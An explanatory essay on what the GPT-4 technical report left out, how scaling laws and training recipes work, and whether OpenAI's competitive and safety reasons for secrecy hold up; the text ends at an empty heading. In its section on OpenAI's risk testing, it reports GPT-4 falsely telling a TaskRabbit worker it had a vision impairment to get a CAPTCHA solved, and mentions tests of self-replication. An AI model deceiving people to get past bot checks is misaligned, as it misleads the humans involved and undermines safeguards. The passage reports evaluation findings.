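# What the GPT-4 technical report withheld, and how long open models took to catch up

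## How a language model is made, and what a follower needs to know

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The American company OpenAI released it in March 2023 with a long technical report. The report covered test results and safety work but left out the model's design and size, the hardware and computing power behind it, the make-up of its training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Other developers, including some who let anyone download their models, have since reached GPT-4's level. How much the missing facts would have helped them depends on what goes into building such a model and how much of that can be learned from a written report.

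### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The numerical strengths of these connections are the model's parameters, or weights. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights when its predictions are wrong. Most of the strongest models share a general design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out which words in the input matter most, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. A follower therefore learns very little from hearing only that a rival's model is a transformer.

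The network receives text as tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of a word, and the number of training tokens measures how much text the model was trained on. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

Training compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual way to estimate it. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

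C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 this comes to 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues used the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters and got 3.14 × 10²³. The rule ignores the attention step, which for models of this kind usually adds less than 10%.

Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third, so a developer who wants to keep one secret must withhold at least two.

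In a mixture of experts, the network contains many sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them, which reduces the compute per token. The N in the formula then has to be the number of active parameters, those that a given token uses. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) describes two Llama 4 models from Meta with 17 billion active parameters each, and repeats a rumour that a larger model would have 288 billion active out of about 2 trillion. Using that total in the formula would overstate the compute roughly sevenfold. A leaked parameter count is therefore less informative when the model's design is unknown.

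### The stages of training

The main stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it mostly continues whatever text it is given.

Post-training turns the pre-trained model into something people can use. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. This stage uses less compute than pre-training but more human labour, and it relies more on trial and error. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a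 32-billion-parameter model at the Allen Institute for AI, where pre-training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. The team had to repeat each post-training stage with different settings because theory gave them too little guidance to choose the settings in advance.

Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of somebody else's model, the teacher. In the strict sense, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In the looser sense, which is now the common one, it learns only from the teacher's text, which any paying customer of a closed model can collect. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned very capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because the teacher has to exist already, distillation is much better suited to catching up than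 to getting ahead.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. Scores can be misleading if the training text included the test questions. Brown and colleagues tried to filter such overlaps out of GPT-3's data, but found afterwards that a bug had let some through. They could not afford to train the model again, so they dropped the worst-affected tests. Different benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the later Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2 and Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese model of the same size, scored 95.4. On GPQA, a set of science questions, Qwen scored 67.3 and Olmo scored 57.5.

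### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's size, data and compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Researchers obtain one by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results.

Kaplan and colleagues did this first for language models, with networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Given enough data, the loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, by about 5% with each doubling. Changing the network's shape made surprisingly little difference to the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. So, at least for the plain transformers they studied, a competitor would gain far more from learning a model's size than from learning its exact layout.

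Their advice on how to spend a growing budget turned out to be wrong, though, and expensively so. Given ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question with more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods was to fit the loss L with

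L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, the third is the loss added by limited training, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Minimizing L with 6ND held fixed gives the best split of a compute budget between parameters and tokens. All three methods gave nearly the same result, that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion.

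They then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, lists later groups that also found that parameters and tokens should grow roughly equally.

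*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. If D is 20N, then C is 120N², and GPT-3's compute could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That model would have been less than a third of GPT-3's size, trained on more than three times the text, and very likely better.

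This is why a model's size and data quantity are useful for planning. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, a developer often knows its compute budget beforehand and can usually train its largest model only once, so both numbers have to be right the first time. Meta describes how it chose them in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, fitted a scaling law, and extrapolated it to a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters. Meta also used the small models to forecast the large model's benchmark results, across four orders of magnitude in compute, and the forecast was only slightly too low. A follower who knows the size and token count of a successful model has one tested point on such a curve without running these experiments, and can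 estimate the cost of the training run before renting any chips.

However, a published parameter count is only one data point, and it comes from a model trained on another developer's data. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters can vary with the data. Meta's figures work out at about 41 tokens per parameter, double the Chinchilla rule, while *Chinchilla Scaling* mentions work in which higher-quality data called for a lower ratio. Developers also deliberately exceed the optimal ratio, because a small model trained on far more text than the rule prescribes is cheaper to run. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that recent downloadable models had reached about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio by August 2025. A published parameter count therefore reflects both the developer's expected running costs and its knowledge of how to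 train a model well, and a reader cannot easily separate the two.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

GPT-4 is a closed model. OpenAI keeps the parameters, and outsiders can use the model only through the company's products or programming interface. Llama 3.1 405B, the model that came out of Meta's calculation, is open-weight, which means anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own machines and train them further. The download reveals the architecture and the parameter count, because running the model requires both, but it does not include the training text.

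Olmo 3 is fully open. Ettinger and colleagues released the weights along with the training data, code, logs and intermediate versions of the model, so that others can study or repeat every step. Few developers release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source. In ordinary use, then, "open model" means only that the weights are open.

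A developer can publish details about a model without releasing its weights. GPT-3's weights were withheld, as GPT-4's were, but its paper gave the model's size, the number of training tokens and the compute used.

### What a follower may lack

In *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier names four inputs to AI development: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent. When thinking about secrecy, it helps to add a fifth, the knowledge that something works, which is easy to overlook because it is so easy to pass on. A paper can convey that knowledge and some or all of the recipe. A follower has to get the data, chips, money and skilled staff elsewhere.

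Knowing that something is possible can help a follower a good deal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, since after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others work hard to repeat it. A small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's version scored about 80 on a measure where the original scored about 90. A public demonstration is enough to show that something is possible, even without a paper.

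The recipe includes the model size, the token count, the mixture of texts, the training schedule and the order of the post-training steps. Published recipes are usually incomplete. *RedPajama* (2024) tried to rebuild the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model from the fairly detailed description in Meta's paper, guessing wherever it was ambiguous, and produced 1.2 trillion tokens. Its 3-billion-parameter model did well, but its 7-billion-parameter model fell short of Meta's original. *RedPajama* attributes this partly to having to train at lower numerical precision, and suspects that Meta's paper left out some important details of the data. Followers of Olmo 3 don't have to guess in this way, because the release includes 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text for pre-training.

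The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller models are far cheaper. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed roughly three times GPT-3's compute, and at $2 per chip-hour its whole run would have cost about $2.75 million. But that figure excludes the earlier experiments, on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, that Ettinger and colleagues used to work out the recipe. Epoch AI found that most of the compute AI companies buy goes to experiments of this kind.

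A published recipe is most likely to save a follower money by ruling out experiments that would have failed. It is less clear how much it saves. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI can draw on a large body of open research, yet they still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Together, they also spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

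Staff are the other large expense. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that research and development staff, including their equity, account for 29–49% of the full development cost of several leading models, compared with 47–64% for computing hardware and only 2–6% for energy. Skilled staff are also scarce. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some of this money pays for practical skills that are seldom described in publications, such as keeping a thousand chips working together for weeks. Ettinger and colleagues lost at least a day of a five-day reinforcement learning run to instability, even though they had written the software themselves. A team new to the work should expect to lose more time, even with the same recipe.

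## What the GPT-4 report disclosed and what it left out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long but describes how OpenAI built the model in only one paragraph. GPT-4 is a transformer that OpenAI pre-trained to predict the next token, using both public data, such as internet text, and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI then fine-tuned it with human feedback. The paragraph cites competition and safety as reasons for giving "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", dataset construction or training method. The list ends with "or similar", so it covers almost anything else a reader might ask about.

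Three years earlier, Brown and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had answered most of these questions about GPT-3.

| Item | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| Layers | 96, each 12,288 units wide | Withheld |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | Withheld |
| Data mixture | Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) 60%, WebText2 (pages gathered by following links) 22%, two collections of books 8% each, Wikipedia 3%, with rounding | Public and licensed data, proportions withheld |
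| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Withheld |
| Hardware | V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster, number not given | Microsoft Azure, chips withheld |
| Training method | Optimiser, batch size, learning rate and schedule | Names of the stages and of one algorithm, settings withheld |

The GPT-3 paper had gaps too. Brown and colleagues did not say how many chips they used or how long training took, and they described the two book collections only as coming from the internet. But they also listed the dimensions, batch size and learning rate of seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Another team could practise on a small model with known settings before training larger ones.

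### What the missing facts would have been worth

Of everything the GPT-4 report left out, an account of how the dataset was built would probably have saved rivals the most work. The GPT-3 paper shows the kind of detail that was missing. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. They trained a simple classifier to tell curated text from raw web pages, and kept mostly pages that resembled the curated text. They also removed near-duplicate documents, which shrank the datasets by 10% on average. Then they sampled the better sources more often than their size warranted, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text.

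Without a description of a model's training data, a rival has to train small models on different versions of a dataset and compare them. A full account of GPT-4's data might have saved months of these trials, but it would not have removed all of the work. OpenAI had licensed some of the material, so a rival could not simply download it, and the attempt to rebuild LLaMA's data from Meta's paper ran into problems even though the paper's description was fairly detailed.

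The model's size would have been most useful to a rival alongside the number of training tokens, because with both it could have started its own scaling experiments from a proven point near the frontier. A rival would also have wanted to know whether GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. That choice affects the cost of every token, in training and in use, and comparing it properly with a dense model requires building both.

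Disclosing the number and width of GPT-4's layers would have saved a rival almost no work. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that a network's shape has little effect on its performance, and Brown and colleagues chose GPT-3's exact dimensions largely to spread the computation evenly across their chips.

Rivals could have used GPT-4's training compute mainly for budgeting, to decide how much money to raise and how many chips to reserve. Without that figure, a company that guessed too low might find out only after an expensive run had fallen short. But rivals could not have learned how to train a model from it. The type and number of chips would have helped them estimate the price and duration of the run but little else, since a rival with a different cluster would have had to write much of its own software anyway.

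The training method falls somewhere between these. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues raised the batch size gradually from 32,000 tokens to 3.2 million. They increased the learning rate over the first 375 million tokens, then lowered it to a tenth of its peak by 260 billion tokens. Anyone could copy those numbers. Bad settings can ruin a large run, so a proven schedule reduces the risk, though a patient team can usually find a workable one by testing on small models. OpenAI's rule for carrying settings over from small models to a very large one would have been more valuable.

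OpenAI's staff disclosed slightly more when Jeremy Kahn (2023) interviewed several of them for *Fortune* in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says…*. Jakub Pachocki attributed part of GPT-4's improved accuracy to its larger size and additional pre-training data. Ryan Lowe described about six months of fine-tuning, the only figure in the interviews that a rival could use, and said it relied partly on feedback from ChatGPT users and partly on conversations generated by GPT-4.

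### What OpenAI did disclose

OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-4's results. The model scored 86.4% on MMLU, where the best earlier language model under similar conditions had reached 70.7%. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, it scored 67.0%, against 48.1% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5. It placed in about the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. OpenAI also reported poor results, such as a rating below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site. Developers trying to catch up now had public scores to aim for, and they knew that a large improvement over GPT-3.5 was possible.

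OpenAI had to reveal a few facts about the training data to report the scores honestly. It had mixed questions from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K, into pre-training. Parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, had entered the training data by accident, so OpenAI left it out of the results. Nearly all of the pre-training data dated from before the end of September 2021.

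More than half of the document is a system card, which describes the model's risks and what OpenAI did about them. Over 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk, tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found the early versions ineffective at it. The center could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, so OpenAI called the result preliminary. According to the system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, which gave OpenAI a head start of about seven months on anyone who began work after seeing the model in March 2023.

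The nearest thing to a recipe in the document is the system card's description of post-training, which went roughly as follows:

1. Human trainers wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to imitate them.
2. The trainers ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
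3. OpenAI adjusted GPT-4 to earn high scores from the reward model, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO.
4. During that stage, a classifier made from GPT-4 itself compared some answers with a written rubric. It judged, for example, whether a refusal was in the right style, and its verdict counted as an extra reward.

OpenAI had a separate procedure for false statements about text supplied by the user. GPT-4 listed the errors in its own answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version, repeating this up to five times. OpenAI then added the pairs of old and new answers to the reward model's training data.

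OpenAI explained post-training in more detail than any other stage. A competent team could follow the outline, although it would have to find the settings and collect the data for itself. But post-training did little for the exam scores that rivals wanted to match. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%.

Xu and Mustafaraj (2024), in *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI’s GPT Models*, found a similar imbalance when they compared the documents that accompanied each model from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The discussion of limitations grew from about a page and a half for GPT-3 to 17 pages for GPT-4, and the list of who did what grew from one page to three. Information about the development process improved up to GPT-3 and then dropped sharply.

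Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the GPT-4 entry in a transparency index from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quantifies the drop in disclosure. Of ten questions about the training data, OpenAI got credit for two, both for one part of the system card, which explains, among other things, how the company filtered out erotic text. Of seven questions about computing resources and their environmental cost, it got credit for one, because it named Microsoft Azure as the owner of the hardware.

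### Predictable scaling

Only one technical section of the report discusses pre-training at any length. It covers what OpenAI calls predictable scaling, which means using small training runs to forecast how a large model will perform. A run of GPT-4's size costs too much to repeat with different settings, so the team needed methods that behave the same way at every size.

The first forecast was of the model's loss. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured how well each one predicted the text of OpenAI's internal codebase, which was not in the training data. The team then fitted this curve to the results:

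L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's compute to predict its final loss, without using any partial results from the run. The actual loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI describes the accuracy as high and shows the match in a graph, but gives no percentage error.

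Loss is a poor guide to what a model can actually do, so the second forecast was of success on HumanEval. Here the small models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The pass rate for a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work, and OpenAI found that, over a set P of problems, it approximately obeyed

−E_P[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. The left side is the average of minus the logarithm of the pass rate. It is zero for a model that always succeeds, and it rises as failures become more common. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.7 corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 50%. As compute grows, the right side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate climbs towards 100%.

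The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to graph, was very accurate. The other five forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The result is impressive, but it leaves out the hardest problems, where advance warning of a new ability would matter most. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

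The loss forecast gave rivals good evidence that loss still followed a smooth curve at GPT-4's scale, so more compute would very likely produce a better model. It also suggested that a team could settle many of its decisions using models trained with very little compute. If GPT-4 took 100 times GPT-3's compute, a figure chosen only for illustration, the largest run behind the forecast would have used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is between the amounts used to train the 1.3-billion and 2.7-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, and a small company could afford it.

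The method itself was harder to copy. OpenAI gave no values for the constants in either formula. The report's graphs plot compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot work out the absolute amount. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, which separates parameters from tokens, the loss formula depends only on compute, so readers cannot tell from it how OpenAI divided its budget between the two. The report also does not explain the "infrastructure and optimization methods" that made the small runs a reliable guide.

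One clue to those methods is in the bibliography, which includes a 2022 paper by Greg Yang and colleagues on finding good training settings with a small network and transferring them to a large one. Five of that paper's ten authors appear in GPT-4's credits, including the leaders of its work on optimisation and architecture. A specialist could reasonably guess that OpenAI had used something similar, but the paper is one of 34 works cited for a single sentence about recent progress in the field. Two of the others are on mixtures of experts, and the citations don't show which techniques OpenAI adopted.

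Scaling laws were already public, so rivals mostly gained confirmation from the report that the approach still worked. Meta's later paper on Llama 3 was far more useful in this respect because it gave the figures.

### The promise to consult outsiders

Shortly after declining to give details, OpenAI said it planned to share further technical information with "additional third parties" who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It named no advisers and set no date.

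Nobody seems to have shown publicly that this happened. Xu and Mustafaraj noted that OpenAI had not identified any potential independent collaborators and had offered only preliminary ideas about outside auditing. In May 2024, 14 months after the promise, Stanford CRFM's index recorded no new disclosures from OpenAI on any of its questions about data and computing resources.

OpenAI has since worked with outside bodies to test its models for dangerous behaviour, which is a separate job from advising it on what to publish. In a submission published under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it names the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo, as testing partners. These groups can do much of their testing without knowing a model's size or training data.

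OpenAI's later public descriptions of its data remained vague. It said it trained o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025, on public information, material from partners, and contributions from users, trainers and researchers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from a later edition of the index, gave this description a zero for explaining how the company acquires data. OpenAI may have consulted advisers about GPT-4 in confidence, as the wording of the promise allowed, but any such advice produced no visible change.

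### From open papers to a closed one

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its founding statement encouraged researchers to share "papers, blog posts, or code", according to Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, published when GPT-4 came out. In 2019 OpenAI became a "capped-profit" company to raise more money. It also held back its GPT-2 model that year.

OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the trained model because it feared malicious uses, and published a much smaller version instead. By May this had become a "staged release", in which OpenAI put out increasingly large versions and watched for harm. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version was 8% of the full size and the next about a quarter. A version with 774 million parameters followed, and in November OpenAI released the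 full 1.5-billion-parameter model with code. Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI wanted to complete the sequence as a test case for the field.

OpenAI gave selected research institutions the full GPT-2 before the public received it, and published a report on what it had learned. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises the findings. The partners' research suggested that GPT-2's text could be as credible as *New York Times* articles, and OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions already available. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model before it released the weights. Those groups could use a published description of the architecture and training approach, although OpenAI never released the full dataset. Withholding the weights delayed determined followers by months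 at most, but GPT-2 was a small model, and many groups could afford to train one like it.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it published a description of the model but kept the weights private, offering access through an API. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, has 176 billion parameters, almost the same number as GPT-3, which suggests that its developers used the published size as their template. With GPT-4, OpenAI withheld both the weights and the description, so anyone building a comparable model had to choose a size without knowing GPT-4's.

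## Competition and safety as reasons for withholding

OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons in half a sentence and did not argue for either there. One reason can hold while the other fails. The safety argument needs more support because it ought to persuade people with no stake in the company, whereas competition gives a company a reason to protect itself.

### The competitive argument

Spelled out, the argument from competition has three premises:

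1. OpenAI spent a great deal of time and money finding out how to build GPT-4.
2. Rivals who read the details would use them to reach the same level sooner or more cheaply.
3. A lead over those rivals brings in money that pays for further research.

The cost and the threat from rivals are enough to explain why a company would keep quiet, but only the claim about further research could make the secrecy acceptable to anyone else. That claim resembles the usual defence of patents, that nobody will pay for research if others can copy it at once. Unlike a company that relies on secrecy, however, a patent holder has to publish the invention in return for protection.

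GPT-4 was almost certainly expensive to develop. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, told James Vincent of *The Verge* the day after the launch that it took "pretty much all of OpenAI working together for a very long time" (*OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). In a talk at Stanford the next month, published as Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he said that most of the money AI start-ups raise goes to cloud providers, because large neural networks need the compute.

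That second remark limits the argument, because a rival has to pay for its own final training run no matter what OpenAI publishes. Secrecy protects only what OpenAI spent on research, meaning staff time and experiments, including failed ones. This is still a large sum, since most of the compute that AI companies buy goes to experiments.

Rivals would certainly have used the details. Sutskever spoke of "many many companies who want to do the same thing", and BLOOM's developers had apparently already taken their model's size from the GPT-3 paper. It is harder to establish how much time the details would have saved rivals.

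The claim that a lead pays for research is the weakest of the three. It is plausible for one company. Sutskever explained at Stanford that OpenAI became a capped-profit company because donors would not cover the cost of its data centres, and investors expect a return. The claim is much less clear for the industry as a whole. GPT-4 is a transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017, and the scaling laws behind it were also public. If every laboratory had kept such results to itself, each would have had to pay for the same experiments, so a company gains most from secrecy when its rivals keep publishing.

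Secrecy also does not guarantee a lead. OpenAI had disclosed less about pre-training than about any other stage, yet its chief executive told *TIME*, in an interview quoted in ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*, that in pre-training research "we fell behind where we wanted to be".

William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, criticized the secrecy but told an interviewer that OpenAI had "every right to do that as a company". He objected to the precedent it set.

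### The safety argument

The argument from safety is longer, and all of its premises have to hold:

1. GPT-4, or a later model that someone could build by the same methods, can do serious harm.
2. Publishing the details would let more developers build such a model, and sooner.
3. Some of those developers would take less care than OpenAI.
4. Somebody will use the extra time to take precautions.
5. The delay does more good than the loss of outside scrutiny does harm.

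OpenAI came closest to making this case in the system card's "Acceleration" section. It worried that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. This was one reason it gave for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

The premise about less careful developers has some support, although OpenAI was hardly a neutral judge of which companies were careless. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from a Brussels think tank, reports that some AI companies had robust safety procedures in 2024 while others had no structured framework. It adds that Meta later released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

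Anyone with suitable hardware can run downloaded weights. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also strip out a model's safeguards by further training, at little cost, and that the developer can never recall the files. A description of how to train GPT-4 can't be recalled either, but making much use of it takes a large cluster of chips and a skilled team. Publishing it would therefore have helped companies and governments but not a lone criminal, at least not until one of those companies released a model of its own.

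The safety case for withholding a training recipe is weaker than the case for withholding weights, and it depends on a longer chain of events. People often treat the two cases as one, as Sutskever did.

### How Sutskever ranked the reasons

In the interview with Vincent, Sutskever called both reasons "self evident" but said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected this to change, saying that at some point it would be quite easy to cause a great deal of harm with these models, and that it would then make sense not to disclose how they work.

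Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong," Sutskever replied. "Flat out, we were wrong." He reasoned that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would one day be extremely powerful, and that it "just does not make sense to open-source" it. This is an argument against giving away the technology, not against sharing research about it, so a company could accept it and still publish a model's parameter count.

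When Ravi Belani interviewed Sutskever at Stanford in April 2023, he asked whether safety had driven the decision or whether OpenAI had needed cash from Microsoft. Sutskever replied that capability was "still not that high", so safety was not yet the reason, and that for now the field was in a "competitive phase" (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023).

In the same answer, he said that open-sourcing is "a great thing" at lower levels of capability, because it stops a few companies from holding all the power, but that it becomes irresponsible above some level. He did not say where that level lies. His example of a system well beyond it was an AI that, when told to set up a biological research laboratory, would do the paperwork, rent the space and hire the technicians on its own.

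These remarks are probably the best public evidence of OpenAI's motives, partly because an executive who wanted to make the company look good would have put safety first. But they are one person's view, and the technical report lists competition and safety as reasons without ranking them.

### Whether GPT-4 was dangerous enough

OpenAI's own tests mostly support Sutskever's low estimate of the danger. When outside experts asked GPT-4 for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, its answers were often too vague to use, impractical or wrong in ways that could set an attacker back. Longer answers contained more errors, and the model was especially likely to be vague or inaccurate when asked for multi-step instructions.

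The results in cybersecurity were similar. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in its input, but it was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It was no better than existing tools at scouting a network or breaking into one. It did write convincing phishing emails when a tester supplied background on the target. The Alignment Research Center's preliminary tests also found it ineffective at copying itself.

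Two cases were more worrying. In one, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. In the other, a tester connected an early version of the model to a literature search, a chemical database and purchasing tools. The tester used these to find compounds for sale that were similar to a leukaemia drug, and tried to buy one. The supplier asked for a university address, but the parcel arrived at the tester's home. The drug was not dangerous in this context, but the same procedure could have found substitutes for something that was.

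On this evidence, GPT-4 itself was not dangerous enough to justify the secrecy, but there is still a serious argument based on later models. The methods used to build a fairly harmless model also help build its successors, so a developer that waits until a model is plainly dangerous will already have published most of the methods used to build it. OpenAI was also in a better position than anyone to judge how capable its methods could make later models, because it could forecast the results of larger training runs.

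But the argument sets no limit on what to withhold. It would have applied equally to GPT-3, whose size, data mixture and training settings OpenAI had published, and to the scaling laws. To use it, OpenAI would need to say which of the missing facts contribute to dangerous models. A rule for carrying training settings from small models to huge ones might well contribute, but the type of chip surely doesn't. OpenAI didn't make these distinctions and gave the same one-sentence justification for everything it withheld.

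The risk would also have shrunk with time, because developers replace their methods every year or two. OpenAI could therefore have published GPT-4's details after a delay, as it did with the larger versions of GPT-2, but it does not appear to have done so.

### Who would use the extra time

A lead improves safety only if someone uses it to reduce risk. If OpenAI had used its lead only to build the next model sooner, withholding the details would have made the danger arrive sooner.

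The six months before GPT-4's launch are the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. It had a finished model but gave up revenue by not selling access while testers looked for problems. OpenAI also hired expert forecasters to predict how the launch would affect the race between developers. The forecasters predicted that the race would accelerate less if OpenAI waited another six months, or if it launched GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI described the forecasting method as experimental, and released the model in March without waiting the extra six months.

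OpenAI's other findings on acceleration also fit poorly with the idea that secrecy about training was the remedy. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing their demand for competing products. It had also learned from recent launches that keeping quiet does little good when the public can try a striking new ability for itself. These findings suggest that the product itself, which OpenAI released, would set off a race.

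Competition can also erode a company's lead before the company uses the extra time for precautions. *The Verge* noted in the same article that Google and Microsoft were rushing to add AI to their products, and that Microsoft had just laid off a team responsible for keeping its AI products within ethical guidelines. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how a safety test that might delay a release, or an exercise whose findings might block one, threatens a company's competitive position. Each model that a company deploys without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. Safety researchers at several leading laboratories have resigned publicly, saying that products took priority over safety.

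*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind in a simplified race game turned to unsafe development. If real developers behave the same way, secrecy could give the leader room to be careful but make its rivals more reckless, because it works by keeping them behind. The safety argument's premise about careless developers would then become partly self-fulfilling.

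The experiment differs greatly from real AI development because the game was short and the risk fell only on the player who took it. The findings about race position also came from exploratory analysis that was not preregistered. The experiment is a reason to doubt the safety argument, but it does not refute it.

Governments, schools and security teams could use any time gained by withholding details, even if OpenAI did not. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that she worried about AI advancing faster than society can adapt, and she thought OpenAI's reasons for withholding details were good. This version of the argument requires only that the secrecy slowed other developers down.

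### Telling the two motives apart

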